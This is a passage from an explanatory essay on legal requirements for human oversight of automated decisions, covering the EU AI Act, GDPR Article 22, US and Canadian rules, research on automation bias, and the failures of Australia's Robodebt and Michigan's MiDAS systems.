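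The same draft is more lenient on necessity. Under recital 38, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive. This test covers only automated methods, so the small lender would not have to use its employee. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". A lender could therefore cite recital 38 in support of automation even if the article kept its present wording on contracts.

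The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The German complaints Rudl describes were about cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) covers changes on personal data, research, cookies and incident reports, but not automated decisions. The June draft is therefore a guide to the Council's thinking on Article 22, though the governments had four more months to change it.

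The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions. Negotiations with the Council can begin once Parliament has voted, and the present Article 22 applies in the meantime. If both sides keep to their June drafts, they will agree that people have a right not to be subject to these automated decisions, but may still have to settle whether a firm can call automation necessary when an employee could have made the decision.

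## What AI law and employment law require of human oversight

Article 22 no longer applies once an officer has really decided Ruth's case. AI law instead regulates the system, placing duties on whoever built the software and whoever uses it, and most of those duties remain even if an officer signs every letter. Some employment laws work the same way, while others apply only when a person plays a small part in the decision.

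### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These are either parts of products such as lifts and medical devices, or AI systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III. That list, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An AI system that proposed the £120 demand to Ruth would be on the list. So would one that scores borrowers, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. In employment, the list covers recruitment, promotion, termination, task allocation and performance monitoring, according to a summary by the software company INNOQ.

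Annex III also covers AI that assists judges. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions in a case to draft a judgment. Volokh would first use an AI program as an adviser that drafts opinions for judges to correct, and that program would therefore be high-risk.

In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft, because a person's presence does not change what the system is for. The draft also treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision. An office could not avoid the Act by buying one tool to rate Ruth's excuse and another to turn the rating into a recommendation.

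The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and the organisation using it the deployer. One organisation can be both. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an employer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs may take on the provider's duties without having developed anything. These duties include a risk assessment and detailed technical documentation.

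Software that only runs coded rules is probably outside the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system by its capacity to infer outputs from the data it receives, and a recital excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. Comparing 21 days with 14, for example, requires no inference. A benefits office could therefore code the wrong definition of income and send mistaken demands to thousands of claimants without breaching the Act, although the GDPR and administrative law would still apply.

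### The line between preparing a decision and influencing it

Some systems on the list escape the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), in the European Commission's copy of *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

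- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Act's recitals mention software that polishes the wording of a finished document, checks whether a teacher's marks depart from an earlier pattern, or translates documents for a file.

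This exemption is the closest the Act comes to separating the application of a rule from judgement. Germany's section 35a depends on what kind of power the office has, whereas Article 6(3) depends on what part of the work the software does. A language model that finds "5 March" and "18 March" in Ruth's letter and enters them in a form performs a narrow task. If it adds that her reason looks weak, it influences the outcome.

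Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a model condenses Ruth's two-page letter to three lines and leaves out that the office's telephone line was engaged. It makes no recommendation, and its provider could describe the summary as preparation. But an officer who reads only those three lines will decide without a fact that might have excused her. Establishing the facts is part of the decision, and choosing which facts to pass on can determine the result. The better reading is that such a tool influences the outcome when officers rely on its summaries, but the provider has to classify it before any officer has used it.

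Some benefits tools do not need the exemption because they fall outside the list. The European Commission's two examples are a tool that uses anonymised data to match people with support services and pre-fill their applications, and one that only indicates which official should assess a claim. The second can still affect people even though it never evaluates their claims, because one officer may accept most hospital excuses while another accepts few.

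Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Copying the dates of Ruth's hospital stay is not profiling, but estimating from her record how likely she is to be lying is, even if the office uses the estimate only to choose which letters an officer reads first. This rule therefore keeps most learned scores about claimants, borrowers and job applicants in the high-risk class.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the assessment, give it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22, kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. Providers will still state which condition they rely on, but will no longer have to summarise their reasons. A rejected applicant could then learn from the database that a company calls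 its CV tool preparatory, but not the company's reasons for doing so.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
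- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular case not to use it, or to override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. An officer who sees "recover £120" beside Ruth's name is using such a system.

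*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

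The way the two articles divide responsibility makes automation bias hard to deal with. The provider designs the screen and could, for instance, hide the recommendation until the officer has entered a view, but the benefits office controls the caseload. If it gives officers two minutes per file, a well-designed screen and a training course will do little to help them notice Ruth's hospital stay. Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the article does not make this explicit.

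Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not require anyone to review every case. An office could let a model send repayment demands by itself while a trained officer monitors its results and can stop it. That might satisfy Article 14 but still need an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must verify the match separately, with exceptions for the police and border control. The Act does not require this check when a model rates someone as a poor credit risk.

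### The right to an explanation

The GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover people when an officer, rather than an automated system, decided their case. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of them. It lets people demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

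If an officer rejects Ruth's excuse after a model has rated it 3 out of 10, the office should tell her under Article 86 that the model produced the rating, how the officer used it and which facts counted against her. The article does not require the office to reconsider her case, so for that she would have to rely on an appeal or another law.

The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so a borrower refused a loan by an automated system would rely mainly on the GDPR.

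### When the Act's duties begin

Providers and deployers were due to comply with the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits, hiring and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance were late.

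The high-risk rules will not apply to a CV-ranking tool that goes on sale before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities with older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Ruth's benefits office could therefore use a system bought in 2026 for four years before having to meet Articles 14 and 26.

The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 86. Read alone, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A claimant who asked for an explanation before then would probably face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk.

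### American rules and the size of the person's part

American rules tend to depend more on how much a person contributes to the decision. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." Under the city's rules, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached from other factors.

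The second situation is easy to avoid. If a manager gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a reference 30 per cent each, the law applies. If the score and the interview each get 50 per cent, the law does not apply, because the score no longer outweighs every other factor, even though its weight has risen. An employer can also claim to give the interview more weight than its managers do.

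When the law applies, it does not require a person to review anything. The employer needs an independent bias audit no more than a year old, which compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but does not have to offer them another process. Enforcement has been weak. Auditors for the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had found one breach among 32 employers, while they found at least 17 possible breaches among the same employers.

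California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology are closer to Article 22. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the automated-decision requirements by 1 January 2027. These requirements cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only glances at a ranking would not meet these conditions.

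Businesses covered by the California rules must notify people beforehand, explain how the technology works if someone asks, and usually let people opt out. A business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As in Britain, human review can therefore come after the decision instead of before it. The rules do not bind public agencies, so someone in Ruth's position in California could not use them against a benefits office.

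California's Legislature has also passed a bill on dismissals, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. The Legislature had sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom by 3 September, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). In 2025 Newsom vetoed a wider bill that also covered hiring and promotion because, according to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools.

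SB 947 would ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, shows that the ban would also cover deactivation, the term platforms such as Uber use for closing a worker's account. If the system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news story on the website of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. Workers could also ask for the data behind the decision.

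A manager must do more to corroborate a decision than to review it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker, Daniel, because he packed 20 per cent fewer boxes than his colleagues. A manager could review that figure, find the arithmetic correct and approve the dismissal. To corroborate the decision, the manager would presumably need evidence from outside the system, such as shift records, and might find that Daniel had spent a day a week training new staff. Much would still depend on when a system counts as the main evaluator, since an employer could argue that the manager's opinion came first.

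Colorado's 2024 law was broader, covering AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it assisted the decision and could alter the result. The law applied even when a person was involved, though it exempted narrow procedural tasks, as the AI Act does. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notice and on what happens after a refusal. People can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, but businesses have to provide that review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, so a lender could cite staff costs as a reason for refusing one.

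### Canada's scale of involvement

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, matches the person's part to what is at stake. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials to make them, and includes coded rules, which the AI Act leaves out. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

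- Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible.
- Level II decisions have moderate effects that are short-term and probably reversible.
- Level III decisions have high impacts that are hard to reverse.
- Level IV decisions have very high and irreversible impacts.

At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points, and a person must make the final decision. A £120 demand that a claimant can appeal would probably fall at level I or II, unless the department thought many claimants would lose their homes because of it.

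The level also depends on the department's precautions. A raw score above 50 per cent of the maximum means level III. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the marks available for safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, the questionnaire deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. A system at 55 per cent then drops to level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the safeguards prevent mistakes, but they don't lower the stakes for the person affected or make a broken-leg case easier to spot.

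| Rule | Trigger | What the person must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI for a use in Annex III, unless exempt | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Provider first, then national authorities |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Score counts for more than any other hiring criterion, decides alone or overrules people | Nothing | Independent bias auditor and a city agency |
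| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | System decides without real human involvement | Hear an appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| California SB 947, as passed by the Legislature | System is the sole or main basis for discipline or dismissal | Take the decision and corroborate it | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors |
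| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | System materially influences an important decision | Reconsider a refusal on request, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
| Canada's directive | Federal system makes or assists an administrative decision | Take the final decision at levels III and IV | The department, with outside peer review from level II |

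## The case against relying on a human reviewer

Critics doubt the assumption, made in most oversight laws, that a person with the power to change a result will notice when it needs changing. They think an officer who signs the £120 demand sent to Ruth will often miss whatever the software missed, and that the signature will make the demand look better considered than it was.

### A signature that protects the office

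Ben Green made the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for meaningful human input. Green thinks that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they reassure people about software that may be faulty and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for it.

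Suppose Ruth complains that nobody considered her hospital stay. The vendor can answer that its tool only makes recommendations, and the office can answer that a trained officer approved the demand. The officer's name is on the letter, even though the officer may have had only two minutes to read the file.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's cases, which include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Blaming the wrong person is a different problem from the one that worries Green, where nobody takes the blame, but both can happen in one case, if the office disciplines Ruth's officer and leaves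 the software as it was.

Lawmakers have reasons to like human oversight even if it works badly. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, points out that legal decisions have always involved a human decision maker, so putting a person beside the software changes little. A reviewer's involvement is also easy to verify, because a log can show that an officer opened the file and pressed the button, though not that the officer thought about the decision. Koulu fears that oversight will become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

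She adds that turning decision makers into overseers may reduce their discretion. She cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automating the easy part of a job can make the difficult part harder. An officer who no longer decides ordinary claims gets less practice at recognising unusual ones.

### Who decides in fact

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to reject any proposal from a subordinate. But if the subordinate has studied the options and the manager hasn't, the manager will usually approve what the subordinate suggests, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. Real authority therefore depends on who has the information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions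 that shift it to the subordinate.

Suppose Ruth's officer works seven hours a day and has to clear 60 files. Reading a file properly takes half an hour, and approving a recommendation takes two minutes. To clear all 60, the officer can read at most ten properly and has to approve the recommendations in the other 50. The officer formally has authority over every decision but in practice makes only about ten of them.

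The comparison with a subordinate is imperfect because software has no interests of its own. Real authority over the other 50 files belongs to the people who designed the software and the manager who set the target of 60. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case when it looked beyond the lender's right to decide and considered how strongly the lender relied on the score.

More time would give the officer more real authority, but perhaps not enough. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites earlier findings that people can rely too heavily on a system "even when formal authority remains with a person".

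### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system, produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow the system's output even though other available information contradicts it. Ruth's officer would make one by approving "recover £120" with the hospital letter in the file. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the software underpays another claimant and flags nothing, the officer may never open that file.

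The idea comes from research on cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and also had to respond to 100 events by pressing the correct button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right.

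The aid did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Linda Skitka, the psychologist who led the project, reported to NASA in *Automation* that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

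Students with the aid scored 88.67 out of 100 on the whole task, against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the other 12. According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the unannounced events but not of the whole task. An unreliable aid can therefore improve the average result while the person using it fails to correct its mistakes, which supports using software but not relying on a person to check it.

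Too much faith in the aid does not fully explain the errors, because the students guessed that it announced events about 81 per cent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 per cent. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. People often put in less effort when they share a task, and Skitka's group thought that people may treat a computer as another member of the team. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds two more of the group's explanations, that people avoid mental effort where they can and that they tend to defer to a computer as an authority.

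People also monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research. Benefits officers who have to meet a daily target and answer the phone work under those conditions. Green made a similar point to the Financial Times about the people who review bans on Gmail accounts. They have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

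Experience did not stop professional pilots from acting on a false computer warning. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not justify doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An officer who writes "I considered all the evidence" may therefore be honest but wrong.

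The students in the simulator had ten seconds to react to a gauge, while a benefits officer can reread a letter. But the students had the right answer on the screen, whereas Ruth's officer may have to find it on the second page of a letter and then decide whether it matters.

### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate cannot show whether reviewers read the files or improve the results. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 files, and two officers each review all of them. Martin is bored and reverses 5 per cent at random. He spoils 45 correct results and fixes five wrong ones, leaving 860 right. Leila reads the files, catches half of the 100 errors and mistakenly reverses 1 per cent of the correct results. She fixes 50 and spoils nine, leaving 941 right, yet her override rate is 5.9 per cent, close to Martin's.

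| Reviewer (invented figures) | Wrong results fixed | Correct results spoiled | Override rate | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 900 |
| Martin | 5 | 45 | 5% | 860 |
| Leila | 50 | 9 | 5.9% | 941 |

The office would get better results without Martin, but a manager who saw only the override rates would think he and Leila were doing much the same job.

Whether a reviewer helps depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of files the software gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and s the share of its correct results that the reviewer spoils. If every mistake is equally costly, the reviewer improves the results when:

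(1 − a)c > as

Dividing both sides by s(1 − a) gives:

c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, then to reduce errors overall a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a correct one. Leila meets this threshold because she is 50 times as likely, but Martin does not because he is equally likely to reverse either. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 49, and Leila only just helps. Reviewers therefore need to be more discerning as the software improves, even though they see fewer errors to learn from.

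To estimate c, someone must also check results that the reviewer approved. Rereading only the overrides would show that most of Leila's were right and most of Martin's were wrong, but not how many errors each had missed. If the office rechecked 200 approved files from each reviewer, without showing the checkers the software's answers, it would expect to find about 20 errors in Martin's files and 11 in Leila's.

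A missed error is not always automation bias, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the software. To check, an office can copy the design of the cockpit experiment and give two similar groups of officers the same 40 files, all with wrong recommendations, but show the recommendations to only one group. If officers without them wrongly refuse ten claimants and officers with them wrongly refuse 24, the recommendations account for 14 extra mistakes in 40 files. The office should also include files with errors that the software did not flag, since an officer who rejects bad recommendations may still overlook these.

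Both tests need a right answer, and people may never agree on what counts as a "good reason". Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem in a study at the admissions office of a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to over 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. If the officers were relying on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher one, but on average this made no meaningful difference.

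That result is limited evidence against the critics. The university told officers to treat the score as a rough signal, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. Officers who barely use a score will not follow its errors or benefit from its accuracy. The experiment also did not test whether officers would notice an obvious mistake.

### Changing the form of review

If reviewers miss mistakes because of how an office organises their work, one common suggestion is to require a second signature. Skitka tested this with 144 students, split into equal numbers of one-person and two-person crews. The second person had to watch for the same events while doing multiplication problems, much as a colleague checks files between other jobs. Pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Adding "Verify" to each instruction from the computer made no difference, and neither did telling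 students that they must check every instruction.

Training was more useful. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. These results suggest that awareness would prevent some wrong refusals but do little for claimants whose files the software never flags.

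In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its answer before they judged, and others judged first. Wrong answers from the system made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the answer first. Green also considers judging first promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they used a computer's advice, such as asking for their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

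Having officers judge every case before they see the software's output costs as much as having no software. In the invented office with 50,000 cases a year, doing this for a random one in 20 cases would cut the cost from £2.5 million to £125,000. It would also record what officers think without the software, which the office needs to know to measure automation bias.

Letting people adjust a result can also make it worse. In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), participants made predictions and could use an algorithm's recommendations. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust what it recommended. But they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, a pattern Lee and colleagues also report, and the final predictions were less accurate. A reviewer with this tendency, who reversed 5 per cent of correct results and only 2 per cent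 of wrong ones, would do more damage than Martin, leaving 857 of the 1,000 files right. The experiment supports Green's claim about false reassurance, since the chance to intervene made people trust the process more while its results got worse.

### Proof before use

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would make the agency, instead of the individual reviewer, responsible for showing that a system is safe. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public must then be able to review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency may not adopt the algorithm without approval.

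Ruth's office might start the first stage by asking whether software should recommend anything about "good reason". If so, the office could take 500 old files on which a panel has agreed the right answers, including 50 with wrong recommendations, and have officers review them at their normal pace. Suppose the officers reverse 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and nine of the 450 correct ones. They catch 40 per cent of the errors and spoil 2 per cent of the correct results, a ratio of 20, well above the nine they need. The office could then show that review helps. But if a later version of the software is right 98 per cent of the time, the same officers would make the results worse, so the office would have to test them again.

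Few existing rules require this. New York City's bias audits don't test whether recruiters correct the tool's mistakes, and Canadian impact assessments don't need approval from a public body that has considered the evidence about reviewers.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, traces automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation, which supports looking beyond the individual. Cutting a reviewer's daily target from 60 files to 30 might reduce errors more than training would, and only an examination of the whole office would show that.

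Requiring proof before use also has weaknesses. Officers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than usual. An office can reduce this problem by slipping test files into normal work after launch. Small councils may not be able to afford the trial, although several councils using the same software could share the cost. Public approval may also become a formality. Few voters will study a benefits office's error rates, and a majority who never claim benefits may approve a harsh system. Koulu's complaint that a procedure can be easy to verify but meaningless would then apply to the public vote as well as to the officer's click.

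### What individual review can still do

A reviewer can be worth having without catching every mistake. Leila misses half the errors, but the office still gets 41 more files right than it would without her. Critics who point out how much reviewers miss should compare the software's results with and without a reviewer.

Professionals also do better in some workplaces than students do in a simulator. Besides the admissions officers who ignored arbitrary differences in scores, Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm to find students who needed help. The advisers probably based about two-thirds of their interventions on information the algorithm did not have. Evidence from courts and child-welfare offices is more mixed.

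A sense of accountability may also help, though an employer cannot easily impose it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But trying to create that feeling by making pilots answer for their performance had no significant effect. A benefits office should probably give officers enough time and authority to take responsibility for a decision, since threatening to blame them would only produce Elish's crumple zone.

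The best reason to keep individual review is that some reviewers do a different job from the one in these experiments. An officer who checks a stream of recommendations has to find rare errors with no sign of where they are. An officer who hears Ruth's objection knows that something may be wrong and has her account of what it is. In the earlier example, the software got 2,000 of 50,000 cases wrong, and 3,000 people objected, 1,000 of them correctly. To correct more results than they spoil, an officer reviewing every file must be more than 24 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a correct one, because there are 24 correct results for every wrong one. Among the objections there are only two correct results for every wrong one, so the officer needs to be just over twice as likely. An officer too inattentive to improve results by reviewing every file could therefore still improve them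 by hearing appeals.

An audit cannot do this job. It may show that the software treats hospital patients too harshly, and the office may correct the rule next year, but Ruth needs someone to consider her reason before her rent is due. Ji criticizes research on oversight for concentrating on the operator, and asks whether the person affected can question and change the decision. Koulu has doubts about oversight, but she also thinks being heard matters to people, especially in exceptional circumstances. She notes, however, that courts and agencies already settle many routine cases without hearing people in this way.

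Reviewing objections does not help the other 1,000 claimants with wrong decisions, who never objected. Some will have assumed the computer was right, and others will have been too ill to write. Nobody will find their cases unless the office checks a sample of the decisions that no one objected to.

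## Can the scope of a rule be settled in advance?

An agency that automates a rule has to decide beforehand which cases the rule covers and what evidence will show that a case is covered. Supporters of coded rules think agencies can usually do this, while those who think applying a rule always takes judgement expect the code to keep sorting some cases wrongly. The failures of real systems are useful evidence only once their cause is known. The code may have misapplied a sound rule, the agency may have mistaken what the rule covered, or it may have removed the person who would have noticed the error.

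### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculates them from a person's income in each fortnight. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme compared the income people had reported with tax office data. The tax data gave a yearly total, so the system divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this suggested an overpayment, the government issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*.

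An example with simple invented figures in place of the real Australian rates shows how this created debts. Mia works full time from July to December and earns $2,000 a fortnight. She then returns to university, earns nothing from January to June, and receives a student payment of $500 a fortnight. Under the income test, she can earn $100 a fortnight without reducing her payment, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. Her pay for the July-to-June tax year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, or an average of $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

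| Per fortnight (invented figures) | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit she was due | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claiming | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

The system would demand 13 × $450 = $5,850 from Mia, who owes nothing.

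Averaging gives the right total when pay is steady, or when it varies only within the range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents, here from $100 to $1,100 a fortnight. Suppose a man on benefits all year earns nothing in one fortnight and $2,000 in the next. He is due $500 for the first and nothing for the second. Averaging treats him as earning $1,000 in each, which would entitle him to only $50 a fortnight, so it creates a debt of $400. Small earnings can produce the opposite error. Someone who earns nothing and then $200 is due $950 over the two fortnights, but averaging would make it $1,000. The large errors therefore fall on people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to claim.

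Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme, made the same point in The Conversation. Averaging in effect treated earnings as stable all year, but stable earnings were unlikely for anyone without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The legal rule was quite precise. To claim money back, Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight. LSJ, an Australian law journal, quotes an expert who explains that nobody can be satisfied of that from an annual figure. A program with the person's pay for each fortnight could have applied the rule correctly. The scheme failed earlier, in establishing the facts, because it used a guess in place of the person's actual fortnightly income.

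The problem was also foreseeable. LSJ reports the commission's finding that officials had used averaging "relatively seldom" before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement. The commission also heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence for Hart's point that lawmakers cannot anticipate every case, and better evidence about the effects of removing people from decisions. Under the older practice, someone had to deal with the recipient before averaging the income, whereas Robodebt left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

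Even with accurate fortnightly data, some decisions would have required judgement. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the commission's explanation that people's earnings might be irregular and that the periods in which they earned them did not necessarily match Centrelink's fortnight. If a café pays Mia monthly, somebody has to decide how to divide the month, but an agency can answer that sort of question once for everyone.

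Huggins points out that Australian courts decide what a statute means only when they have an actual dispute before them, so an agency cannot ask a court to approve its reading while programmers are building the software. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued to raise debts from averages alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. By then the government had issued more than $1.7 billion in unlawful notices and wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The commission recommended a statutory body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could check a system before anyone sues.

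### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan automated a much vaguer test than Australia's. In 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with information from employers. When the two conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If no satisfactory answer came back, the system could record a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefit and faced a penalty of up to four times that amount.

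The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff involvement and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong. That figure does not measure the error rate across all claims or how much real fraud MiDAS missed.

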